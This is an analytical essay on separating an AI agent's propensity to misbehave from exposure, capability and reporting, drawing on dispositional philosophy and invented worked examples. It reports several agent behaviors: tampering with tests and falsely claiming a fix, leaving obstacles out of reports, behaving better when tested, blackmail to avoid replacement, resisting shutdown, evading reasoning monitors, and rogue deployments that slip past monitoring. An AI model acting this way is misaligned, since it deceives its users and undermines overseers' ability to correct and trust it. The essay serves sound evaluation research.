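# Separating disposition from capability and opportunity in AI agent misbehavior rates

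## What goes into a count of agent misbehavior

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that uses software tools to act over many steps with limited human intervention. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and run experiments. Some agents have deceived their users about the state of the work, cheated on tasks or taken drastic actions nobody asked for. People reported such cases more often during 2025 and 2026 than before.

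A count of misbehavior reports can grow because newer agents are more inclined to misbehave, but also because people use agents more, agents have more opportunities to misbehave, agents get better at carrying out misbehavior, or more people are watching. Anyone who wants to know about inclination has to separate it from these other causes.

### Agents, runs and incidents

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent by a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome, and repeats. Software around the model turns its output into actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and feeds the results back to the model. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. The loop matters for counting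 because each pass adds another action that could be a misbehavior.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. In ordinary use, it begins when someone hands the agent a task and ends when the agent reports back or someone stops it. Testers usually repeat the same task several times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an ongoing record from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses six independent runs per task, each with a limit on time and on how much text the model may use. An agent may behave well in five runs and badly in the sixth, so we describe misbehavior as a rate.

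Misbehavior is an action against the known wishes of the user, operator or developer. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a function that calculates shipping charges, and wants it to pass every test (tests are small programs that check whether code gives the right answers). The agent can't find the fault, so it opens the test file, changes the expected charge from 12 dollars to the 9 dollars that the faulty function produces, and reports that it has fixed the function. Every test now passes, but the shop still charges the wrong amount. This edit counts as misbehavior because the developer plainly wanted a working function. The same edit might have been fine if the developer had asked the agent to update old tests to match a new price list.

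The case becomes an incident only if someone notices and records it. The developer might read the changed lines, spot the new figure and post a complaint. But if a customer queries the charge first, the developer might correct it by hand without learning why the test passed, and the misbehavior would never be recorded as an incident.

### The accounting identity

The steps between an agent at work and an entry in somebody's list of incidents fit into one line:

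> reported incidents = runs × opportunities per run × probability of an attempt per opportunity × probability that the agent completes the attempt × probability that someone notices and reports it

An opportunity is a point in a run at which a given misbehavior is available to the agent. In the shipping case, it arises when the agent can edit the test file and has not yet fixed the fault. The attempt begins when the agent makes the edit. It is completed if the altered test is accepted, and fails if, for example, an automatic check rejects any change to test files.

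The identity is true by arithmetic. Opportunities per run is total opportunities divided by runs, the attempt probability is attempts divided by opportunities, and so on along the chain. When the factors are multiplied, the intermediate quantities cancel, leaving the number of reports. The disputes are about the size of the factors, most of which nobody has measured for agents in everyday use.

Only the third factor is the propensity, the probability that an agent attempts a misbehavior given an opportunity of a stated kind. Propensity is the measured form of a disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, though dispositions are awkward to define for a language model. It concerns conduct rather than motive. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, an essay from early 2024, describes such measurements as showing which behaviors a model prioritizes, whatever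 the reason. Runs and opportunities per run together make up exposure, the amount of activity in which misbehavior could occur (whether to divide by runs, hours or opportunities also matters). Completion depends largely on capability, what the agent can do when it tries. Noticing and reporting depend on who is looking, what records they keep, whether they report what they find, and how well the agent hides what it did.

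Opportunities per run are easy to overlook, because a run in which no opportunity came up looks just like a run in which the agent behaved well. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measured the difference for prompt injection, an attempt to redirect an agent with planted text. The experimenters recorded whether the planted text reached the agent, which it did in 53.4% of 33,814 runs. Qwen3.5 122B-A10B read the text in only 44% of its runs. It failed in 22% of those runs, or 10% of all its runs. The 10% figure reflects both how the agent handled the text and how often it came across it.

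The definition of propensity includes the words "of a stated kind" because a rate pooled across different kinds of opportunity depends on their mix. Suppose an agent attempts to cheat at 1% of its opportunities on easy tasks and at 5% on hard ones. Its overall rate is 2% if a quarter of its opportunities come from hard tasks and 4% if three quarters do, even though the agent has not changed. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticizes many existing propensity tests for reducing behavior to a single score that shifts with the mixture of situations in the test, and for confusing propensity with capability when those situations differ in difficulty.

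### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They compare one year of use of an old model with one year of use of its successor.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 20,000 | × 2 |
| Opportunities per run | 0.5 | 1.5 | × 3 |
| Probability of an attempt per opportunity (the propensity) | 2% | 1% | × 0.5 |
| Probability of completing an attempt | 30% | 80% | × 2.67 |
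| Probability of a report | 10% | 10% | × 1 |
| Reported incidents | 3 | 24 | × 8 |

The old model has 5,000 opportunities to misbehave, makes 100 attempts and completes 30 of them, and people report 3. The new model has 30,000 opportunities, makes 300 attempts and completes 240, and people report 24. Reports rise eightfold even though the propensity to attempt misbehavior, given an opportunity, falls from 2% to 1%. More runs, more opportunities per run and a higher completion rate would together have multiplied reports by 16, but the lower propensity halves that increase to a factor of 8.

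Reports still rise fourfold after dividing by the number of runs, from 3 to 12 per 10,000 runs. Reports per opportunity also rise, by a third, because the new model completes a much larger share of its attempts. Only the rate of attempts per opportunity falls, and a collection of public reports contains neither the number of attempts nor the number of opportunities.

The count also depends heavily on what people choose to report. If they notice and report failed attempts at the same 10% rate as completed ones, the old model produces 10 reports and the new one 30, so the same behavior shows up as a threefold rise instead of an eightfold one. And 3 is a small number to infer a trend from. If the old model's expected count is 3 and reports arrive independently, chance alone will give one report or none in about one year out of five.

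### Why the factors move together

Runs, opportunities and completion rates mostly rise together, because all of them respond to capability, so changes in them can't be counted on to cancel out. As agents get better, more people use them and give them longer and harder tasks, and a longer run has more points at which an agent could misbehave. Agents probably also get broader permissions, since an agent that can only read files can't delete them but isn't much use for finishing a project.

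OpenAI's figures for its own research staff show part of this happening. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Use grew much faster. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same release, the daily agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days, and by mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. OpenAI cautions that the success rates reflect more than model quality, since staff may have changed the tasks they hand over as the models improved.

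Outside any one company, the usual measure of task length is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on each task and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5, which METR added to its record in August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) published METR's newer measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports from these measurements that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The comparison with GPT-5 is rough because the newer figure is second-hand and the task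 set changed between the two measurements.

The direction of the trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis including the uncertainty in human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples also don't always represent equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

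The choice of tasks also matters. METR's established suite consists mainly of software problems with answers that a program can check. The November update added more open-ended work, including evaluation design. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Agents can look far weaker on the job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam uses company data to estimate that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's threshold is lower, at 50%, which explains some of the gap but, on Naam's figures, not all of it.

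The most important limit for the accounting identity is that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, in human hours, rather than how long the agent works alone. METR points out that agents typically finish several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. So a doubled horizon is good evidence that people can give agents bigger tasks, but it doesn't show that opportunities per run have doubled.

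The chance that misbehavior gets reported is the factor whose direction of change is hardest to guess. With more users, more people can notice misbehavior, and news stories may prompt them to post cases they would once have ignored. But a more capable agent may be harder to catch. The blogger TheZvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety document for its GPT-6.2 models, in which the company found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

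How cases reach a list can also affect the totals. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogs 487 records, of which 38% involve harm that actually occurred. Of the 285 records that come from security researchers' disclosures and research demonstrations, only 5 involve actual harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. More disclosures and demonstrations would therefore lower the overall share of cases with actual harm, even if no agent changed.

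### Two ways to misread a higher count

An agent can have a higher count of misbehavior without having a worse disposition. Regulators of self-driving cars have faced the same difficulty in interpreting crash counts for years. US carmakers must report certain crashes, but *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company whose cars drive more miles or meet harder traffic has more opportunities to crash, so the raw count cannot separate the quality of its driving from its mileage. The paper adds that an AI model with more users may likewise have more failures without being less reliable. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) found a 4.9-fold rise in incidents that people posted on the social network X, but acknowledges that wider deployment, heavier use or a change in reporting habits might explain it.

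A higher count might reflect only greater exposure, but we can't assume that without measuring it. OpenAI's elevenfold growth in agent work is larger than that 4.9-fold rise, but comparing the two doesn't show that agents became better behaved per hour. The first figure describes one company's research staff, and the second describes posts by the public over a different period.

In the invented example, the new model's 24 reports from 20,000 runs could also have come from a higher propensity. If opportunities per run had stayed at 0.5, the completion rate at 30% and the chance of a report at 10%, the propensity would have had to rise from 2% to 8% to produce 24 reports. An observer who knows only the number of runs and reports therefore cannot tell whether the new model misbehaves half as readily as its predecessor or four times as readily.

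There is some direct evidence that conduct can get worse for reasons other than growing use. In the passages that TheZvi quotes, OpenAI found both GPT-6.2 models similar to GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A larger number of users cannot explain this difference, because it was found in evaluations and not in the field. The result still doesn't isolate propensity, because a model that gets further into its tasks may run into more obstacles that it could leave out.

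## What it means to say an agent has a disposition to misbehave

What an agent is disposed to do depends on its circumstances, so it has no single fixed rate of misbehavior, even though the accounting identity has a single term for propensity. Philosophers worked out much of this dependence long before language models existed, using glasses, wires and poisons as examples.

### The simple conditional analysis

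A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. Calling it fragile means that it would break if someone struck it. The obvious general definition is that a thing is disposed to do X in circumstance C if and only if it would do X if C arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the simple conditional analysis and lists Ryle, Goodman and Quine among those who endorsed it.

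On the simple analysis, the agent that changed a shipping test instead of repairing the code is disposed to tamper with tests if it would edit the test file whenever it could do so and couldn't find the fault. The same can be true of an agent that has never tampered with anything because it has always found the fault. Ten thousand honest runs are very weak evidence about this disposition if the fault was easy to find in every run.

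### Finks, masks and mimics

C. B. Martin published counterexamples to the simple analysis in 1994. In one, a live wire is attached to a device that makes the wire go dead the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live, so it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, but the device would stop it from conducting. Martin called the device an electro-fink, and a disposition that would vanish as soon as the circumstances that trigger it arose is now called finkish. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that the device could be as ordinary as a fast circuit breaker.

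A coding agent could also have a finkish disposition. Suppose the software around the agent hands any task involving a company's live customer database to a more cautious model. The original model would have wiped the database to clear an error, but it never gets the chance, because the circumstance that would have prompted the deletion also causes the software to replace the model.

Whether this agent has a disposition to wipe databases depends on whether the switching software counts as part of it. For Lewis, a thing's dispositions depend on what it is like in itself. He imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to cast a spell that toughens it if anyone strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from its production line, so Lewis concludes that it is just as fragile as they are. By the same reasoning, two copies of a model have the same dispositions even if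 only one of them is surrounded by switching software. Reid and colleagues count the surrounding software as part of the agent, and on that definition the agent as a whole is not disposed to wipe databases. Either definition works if people use it consistently, but the danger is that one company tests the model with the switching software and another deploys it without.

Sometimes something stops a disposition from showing without removing it. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, even though it won't break when struck. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a poison that is disposed to kill those who swallow it but won't kill someone who takes the antidote. Philosophers call such interference a mask or an antidote.

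The mask that evaluators worry about most is the agent's recognition that it is being tested. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and that they can and do choose to behave better then. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the research organization FAR.AI, one speaker describes an experiment in which removing a model's reasoning about being evaluated increased its covert behavior. That reasoning had therefore been acting as a mask, holding back at least some of the misbehavior.

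Packing material is outside the glass, but a model's belief that it is being tested is presumably inside the model. (A "belief" here is whatever internal state makes the model respond as if someone were testing it.) Philosophers disagree over whether something inside a thing can mask its dispositions. Handfield (2008), in *Unfinkable dispositions*, argues that it can't. On his view, the model is disposed to behave well when it believes it is being tested and to misbehave when it doesn't. Others would say that the model has one disposition to misbehave, which its belief masks. On either view, we can't use a low misbehavior rate among agents that recognized the test to infer the rate among agents that think the work is real.

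It is also possible to make the opposite error and attribute a disposition to an agent that lacks it. Lewis imagined a Hater of Styrofoam who tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dish breaks when struck, but it isn't fragile, and the encyclopedia calls the man a mimicker of fragility. A badly built test can similarly make a model misbehave when it has no disposition to do so. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that resists shutdown in a scenario designed to bring out resistance. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may be one that a carefully crafted scenario could get to do almost anything, in which case its resistance has nothing to do with self-preservation.

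That uncertainty is behind the argument over a well-known experiment in which models facing replacement resorted to blackmail. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Lynch, one of the experimenters, who describes closing off the model's options until the harmful one looked optimal. He denies that this amounted to telling the model what to do, since it could always have accepted being replaced. His reply shows that the scenario left the model a choice, but not how often the model would make the same choice in less contrived settings.

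### Causes inside the model, and matters of degree

Lewis's own repair of the simple analysis is roughly that a glass is disposed to break when struck if it has some intrinsic property, such as a certain molecular structure, that together with the striking would cause it to break, provided it kept that property for long enough. This handles the circuit breaker, since the live wire has the right property until the breaker removes it. It doesn't obviously handle masks, because a packed glass keeps its structure and still doesn't break.

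There is some evidence of such causes in language models. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, describes experiments in which researchers altered the representations of emotion concepts inside Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. This changed how often the model blackmailed people, flattered users, or exploited flaws in how a task was scored. But it is easier to find something that changes a model's behavior than to show that the model has a stable character. Zare argues that good answers in an evaluation can't establish that a model has stable dispositions without evidence that those dispositions persist through disturbances, unfamiliar situations and changed incentives.

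The word "would" creates another problem for the simple analysis. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so an agent may cheat in one run and behave in the next, even in the same situation. Hájek (2016) argues in *Minkish dispositions* that things often have a disposition they might not display in the relevant circumstance, and that dispositions come in degrees.

The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman define dispositions as a matter of degree. In their account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thing is disposed to do X in circumstances C if it would do X in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. One agent is then more disposed to cheat than another if it would cheat in a larger proportion of those cases. This is close to what evaluators mean by propensity, and both have the same weakness, which is that there is no neutral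 way to weigh the infinitely many possible cases, some of which matter more than others. An evaluator who picks 200 tasks for a test is therefore also choosing a weighting, even if no one justifies it.

### Capability, single acts, intentions and mistakes

Capability and disposition both concern what would happen under certain conditions. An agent's capability to deceive is how well it would deceive if it tried, while its disposition to deceive is whether it would try if given the chance. A strong model may be able to write a convincing false report but not do so even when it has the chance.

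A single act of misbehavior is weak evidence of how often an agent tends to misbehave. An agent that cheats once can cheat in that situation, but its rate of cheating there could be one in ten or one in ten thousand. A clean record can also mislead, because an agent that cheats at 1% of its opportunities has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without cheating.

Intention is harder to pin down, and most propensity tests don't try to measure it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the view of some philosophers that to believe or desire something just is to have suitable dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. Even if they are right, no single rate of sabotage could establish that an agent wants to stay in operation, because that desire would require a whole pattern of conduct.

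Järviniemi and colleagues show how easily a single misbehavior rate can mislead us about what a model wants. Suppose a newly trained model interferes with shutdown procedures much less often than other models do. It might care less about its own survival, or it might just be more reluctant to interfere with any process that people have set up. These explanations predict different behavior when the threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. To tell them apart, the researchers would compare how often the model interferes when interfering could save it and when it couldn't. They also call the behavior they study "unsanctioned" instead of "misaligned", because "misaligned" suggests that the model's values differ from ours, and other explanations often fit the evidence too.

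An agent can also act against someone's wishes by mistake, for example because it misread the request or was wrong about what was in a folder. A misaligned agent understands those wishes well enough and acts against them anyway. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can correct the agent's information and see whether its conduct changes. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) drew a similar distinction when it left risks from incompetent performance out of its scope.

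Some uses of the term "propensity" cover more than willingness to misbehave. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to consider risks that come from a model's propensities. Its examples include both misalignment with human intent and a lack of reliable performance, according to a summary by the law firm BCLP. That list is sensible for a regulator interested in harm. But unreliable performance is a tendency to fail, and a falling failure rate would not show that an agent had become less willing to cheat.

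### Four test cases

An agent can have a disposition to deceive but hardly any capability to do it. For example, it might fail to get a program to work, report that every test passed, and attach a log full of failures, so that the user sees through the lie at once. Such an agent has a high attempt rate and a completion rate near zero. If we counted only successful deceptions, it would look honest, and a more skillful successor with the same disposition would look worse. However, if the agent is too weak to read the log, its false report may be a mistake rather than an attempt to deceive.

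An agent that could easily forge a test result may never have a reason to, because it can solve every task people give it. Its clean record then tells us almost nothing about what it would do if it got stuck. It may still have a disposition to forge results that no task has triggered. To find out, we would have to give it a task it can't solve, let it edit the test file, and watch what it does. In the meantime, Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned.

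An agent that deletes files because it misread an instruction has not necessarily misbehaved. For example, a user writes "clear out the old reports", meaning the duplicates, and the agent deletes everything more than a year old. The user posts a complaint, and the deletion is recorded as an incident. But the agent didn't act against a wish it knew of, and if it leaves the files alone once the user explains, this was a mistake. If the user had also told it to ask before deleting anything, ignoring that instruction would be misbehavior. I would also be wary of calling it a mistake if an agent's misreadings nearly always made its task easier to finish.

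The hardest case is an agent that misbehaves under only one wording of the prompt. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure will use harmful tools, found a similar effect. Renaming the tools raised the rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini misused them from 15.8% to 59.3%. The paper attributes this to the model relying more on verbal cues than on reasoning about consequences. Since new names nearly quadrupled the rate, it is unclear whether either figure describes a disposition.

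### A narrow disposition, or none?

One can argue that an agent that misbehaves under only one phrasing of a prompt has no disposition to misbehave. We ascribe dispositions in order to explain and predict. Calling a glass fragile is useful because it covers knocks, drops and squeezes that nobody has tried yet. If an agent deletes files under one phrasing but behaves under every close paraphrase, saying it has a disposition to delete files leads to mostly false predictions. If one phrasing were enough, nearly every model would also be disposed to nearly every behavior, because someone who tries enough phrasings can probably find one that produces it. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in wording among the ways in which language models are unreliable, which suggests a malfunction more than a tendency towards harm.

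One can reply that the agent does have a disposition, but a narrower one. Philosophers answer cases of finks and masks the same way. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen say that a packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. Likewise, our agent is disposed to delete files only when the prompt has that wording. This is a real fact about the agent, and anyone who plans to use the wording needs to know it.

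The reply seems right, but each added condition makes the claim safer and less informative, until it is trivially true. So a narrow disposition is worth positing only if it also covers cases that nobody used to discover it. If the deletion recurs with new files, new users and slight variations of the phrase, there is a disposition to measure. Its practical importance also depends on how common the circumstance is. A phrase that only a tester would write matters little, while one that a popular coding tool puts into every prompt could produce thousands of deletions.

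An object or agent can also have a disposition that it doesn't show in every case. Hájek discusses a delicate crystal glass that can withstand a strong blow at exactly the right point and angle but is still extremely fragile. Similarly, an agent that cheats under every wording except one is disposed to cheat, and a test that happens to use that one wording will miss the disposition.

### Why a propensity is not one number

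Propensity is therefore a function that maps each situation to the probability that the agent attempts to misbehave in it. Averaging over situations gives a single number, but that number depends on the mix of situations, as in the earlier case of easy and hard tasks. Changing the mix can change which of two agents looks worse.

Suppose agent A attempts to cheat at 0.5% of its opportunities when its instructions mention that a person will review the work, and at 6% when they don't. Agent B's rates are 2% and 3%. (These figures are invented.) If w is the share of opportunities with a mention of review, the overall rates in percent are:

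> A: 0.5w + 6(1 − w)
>
> B: 2w + 3(1 − w)

The two agents' average rates are equal when w is two thirds, and A has the lower rate only when w is above that, so neither agent is simply more disposed to cheat. Knowing that A responds strongly to the prospect of review, while B hardly responds at all, is more useful than knowing either average.

Two propensities are comparable only if they refer to the same things, or if someone has shown that the differences don't matter. A report of a propensity should state at least the following.

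| What to state | How a difference can spoil the comparison |
|---|---|
| Kind of act | One test counts any false statement as deception, and another counts only statements that the agent had evidence against. |
| Kind of situation | One agent faces tasks it can solve honestly, and the other faces impossible ones. |
| Prompt | One set of instructions forbids editing the tests, and the other doesn't mention them. |
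| Tools and surrounding software | One agent can ask a person for help, and the other can only proceed or give up. |
| Sampling | One tester runs each task once with little randomness, and another runs it fifty times with more. |

Sampling is the easiest of these to forget. If a tester sets the randomness to its minimum, the model gives roughly its most likely response every time, and a misbehavior with a 5% chance may never appear. The number of runs also matters, because an agent is much more likely to cheat in at least one of fifty runs than in a single run.

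Järviniemi and colleagues mainly study how the misbehavior rate changes as they alter the situation, because these changes help distinguish between explanations that could all account for a single rate.

### How evaluators came to separate propensity from capability

The vocabulary is recent. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* traces the term "alignment evaluations" to December 2021 and "propensity evaluations" only to October 2023. Between those dates, Shevlane and colleagues wrote that developers should find out whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and, separately, whether it has the propensity to do so, a division that has lasted. In July 2023, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger described an alignment evaluation as a test of "under what circumstances a model would actually try to do some task". His definition already covered what a model attempts under particular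 circumstances, rather than whether it succeeds.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and similar behavior, added opportunity to the distinction between capability and disposition in November 2023. Its auditing framework separates what a system does from its capabilities, its propensities and its "available affordances", meaning the resources and opportunities its environment gives it to affect the world. One example is GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that usually refused to write harmful content. People could get around its training and make it write such content, so it had the capability but lacked the propensity.

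The forum essay of early 2024 argues that many supposed tests of propensity depend heavily on capability. Its best example is the difference between honesty, saying what you believe, and truthfulness, saying what is true. A model that learns more facts will score better on truthfulness even if it is no more honest. The essay argues that the effect of capability on harmlessness scores is even less clear, because a more capable model with the same inclinations could do harm more effectively but also hide it better, so its score might move either way. To test honesty, the essay suggests using only questions to which the model knows the answer. Where a rate varies a lot between scenarios, it recommends splitting the scenarios by condition until the rate within each group is fairly steady.

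The essay was published as unfinished and not especially satisfactory work, and it describes its sorting of propensities by capability-dependence as largely speculative. It is valuable as an early sorting of concepts but contains no measurements of its own.

European policy adopted the distinction soon afterwards. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, developers following the EU code should consider propensities and affordances as well as capabilities when they identify risks.

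Later research has tried to test disposition and capability separately. *SchemeArena* (2026) examines scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. It measures propensity by whether agents scheme on their own, and capability by whether they can carry out a scheme with guidance from the experimenters. An agent that readily tries to deceive but does it badly would score high on propensity and low on capability, a difference that a single success rate would hide.

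*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* used questions easy enough that a wrong answer would reflect a model's propensities rather than a lack of capability. It also gave each task an ideal range for a trait, instead of assuming that more of the trait is always better or always worse. The propensities it estimated on one set of questions predicted behavior on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted better than either alone, which is good evidence that the two are worth measuring separately. However, the traits were a preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, introversion, and a model's willingness to make claims about things it doesn't know, and only the last is at all close to misbehavior. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, published in October 2026, extends the method to more traits, which a team of AI researchers, psychologists and other behavioral scientists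 selected from existing psychological testing of AI.

None of these designs prevents testing itself from hiding an agent's disposition. METR is considering highly realistic simulations, though it doesn't know whether they are feasible, and is exploring ways to detect when a model is thinking about being tested, using its internal activity or written reasoning. It may also look at how companies could track and investigate worrying behavior in real use, where the agent has less reason to suspect a test but nobody controls which opportunities to misbehave it gets.

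## Opportunity, and what to divide the count by

In real use, nobody controls how many chances to misbehave an agent gets. To compare two models or two years, we have to divide the count of misbehavior by some measure of exposure, and whether the rate goes up or down can depend on which measure we choose.

Road safety statisticians faced this problem early. Annual traffic deaths in the United States roughly tripled between the early 1920s and the early 2020s, but Americans drove so much more that deaths per mile fell by more than 90%. Dividing by miles accounts for the growth in driving, but the rate still depends on the mix of roads, since a mile of motorway is safer than a mile of country lane. It also depends on the quality of hospitals, since better surgery reduces deaths without making anyone a better driver.

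The sociologist Sarah Boggs made a similar argument about crime in *Urban Crime Patterns*, a 1965 study of St. Louis. Crime rates usually divide the number of crimes by the number of residents. A city center has few residents but many shops, parked cars and passers-by, so its rate looks very high. Boggs argued that each type of crime needs its own denominator, based on the targets available, such as parking space for car theft. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, because one that can't edit test files has no opportunity to tamper with them.

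### Five candidate denominators

In the earlier worked example, an old model made 100 attempts at misbehavior in a year and its successor made 300. The table below adds invented figures for users, steps and hours.

| Denominator | Old model | New model | Attempts per unit, old | Attempts per unit, new | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,600 | 10 per 100 | 18.8 per 100 | × 1.9 |
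| Runs | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1 per 100 | 1.5 per 100 | × 1.5 |
| Steps | 500,000 | 4,000,000 | 2 per 10,000 | 0.75 per 10,000 | × 0.38 |
| Hours | 2,500 | 8,000 | 4 per 100 | 3.75 per 100 | × 0.94 |
| Decision points | 5,000 | 30,000 | 2 per 100 | 1 per 100 | × 0.5 |

The same 300 attempts make the new model look almost twice as bad as the old one, or less than half as bad.

Dividing incidents by users corrects only for how many people use an agent. Active accounts are easy for a company to count, but one may belong to a hobbyist and another to a firm running hundreds of agents. Agent work per researcher at OpenAI grew elevenfold, so incidents per user could have grown elevenfold too without any change in how the agents behaved.

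Dividing by runs also corrects for how many tasks each user gives to agents. Developers can count runs from their logs once they decide what counts as a run. If an agent starts 20 helper agents, that could be one run or 21. The rate per run still mixes short, easy tasks with long, hard ones, so it will usually rise as people trust agents with bigger jobs.

A step is one pass through the agent's loop, usually with one tool call, and the software around the model can log each one automatically. Dividing by steps corrects for the length of runs but can overcorrect. In the table, steps per run quadruple while opportunities per run only triple, so the rate per step falls further than the propensity does. Most steps, such as opening a file to read it, give an agent little chance to do anything wrong. Steps also differ in size, so a model that writes one long command where another writes five short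 ones will have a higher rate per step, even if the two misbehave equally often on the same task.

Hours can mean clock time, which comes from timestamps, or human time, the hours a skilled person would need for the same tasks. Clock time depends on hardware speed and includes time spent waiting for programs to finish. If a company buys faster machines, its agents will misbehave more often per hour. Human time avoids this, which makes it better for comparing models, but someone has to time people on the tasks or estimate how long they would take. Clock time is better for some purposes, such as estimating how many alarms a person watching agents overnight should expect. Neither measure accounts for whether the agent had a chance to misbehave during a given hour.

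Decision points are the opportunities in the accounting identity, and only dividing by them gives the propensity. This corrects for differences in adoption, workload and length, but not for differences in the mix of opportunities, so we still have to report easy and hard cases separately. Decision points also take by far the most work to count, because someone has to read the transcripts and mark every point at which the agent could have tampered with a test, including those where it didn't. It takes less work to have a program count a stand-in, such as every time a test fails while the agent has permission to edit it, but the program will miss any opportunity its designers didn't think of.

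Collections of public incident reports rarely include any of these denominators. A company that keeps full logs could calculate the first four quickly and estimate the fifth from a sample of transcripts.

### METR's different use of the word

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses "opportunity" differently, to mean whether an agent's attempt at a harmful action could succeed, given the safeguards. The report assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and sorts the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity.

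In terms of the accounting identity, METR's "motive" is close to the propensity, while its "opportunity" mostly affects the probability of completing an attempt. For example, an agent may be able to edit a test file in a project where an automatic check rejects every such edit. The agent is at a decision point because it can try to tamper, but it has no opportunity in METR's sense. Another agent may work where nobody checks anything and never encounter a failing test, so tampering would succeed but the agent has no occasion to try it.

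METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make it highly robust. Some of the evidence on opportunity came from a METR researcher who played a misbehaving model inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Such evidence helps predict how many attempts would get past the safeguards, but it can't serve as a denominator because it doesn't measure how often an agent had the chance to make an attempt.

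### A constant risk per step

Longer runs contain more misbehavior even if the agent is equally well behaved at every step. Let h be the chance that it misbehaves at any one step, whatever happened before. It gets through a single step without misbehaving with probability 1 − h, and through n steps with probability (1 − h)^n, so:

> P(at least one misbehavior in n steps) = 1 − (1 − h)^n

At a per-step misbehavior rate of h = 0.1%, a run of 50 steps has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one misbehavior, and a run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance. Moving an agent from the shorter runs to the longer ones would multiply the share of runs with misbehavior by about 13, even if h stayed the same.

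The formula also works in reverse. If testers know what share P of runs of length n contained a misbehavior, the risk per step is:

> h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

For example, an old model might misbehave in 2% of its 50-step runs and a new one in 15% of its 500-step runs. The new model misbehaves more than seven times as often per run, but its risk per step is slightly lower, at 0.033% compared with 0.040%. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the risk per step, h, stays constant during a run.

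### Checking whether the risk is constant

The best-known argument for a constant risk concerns failure rather than misbehavior. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Each agent then has a half-life, so one that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Under this model, the task length for 80% success should also be about a third of the length for 50% success. METR had measured these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord thought close enough given the noise in the data.

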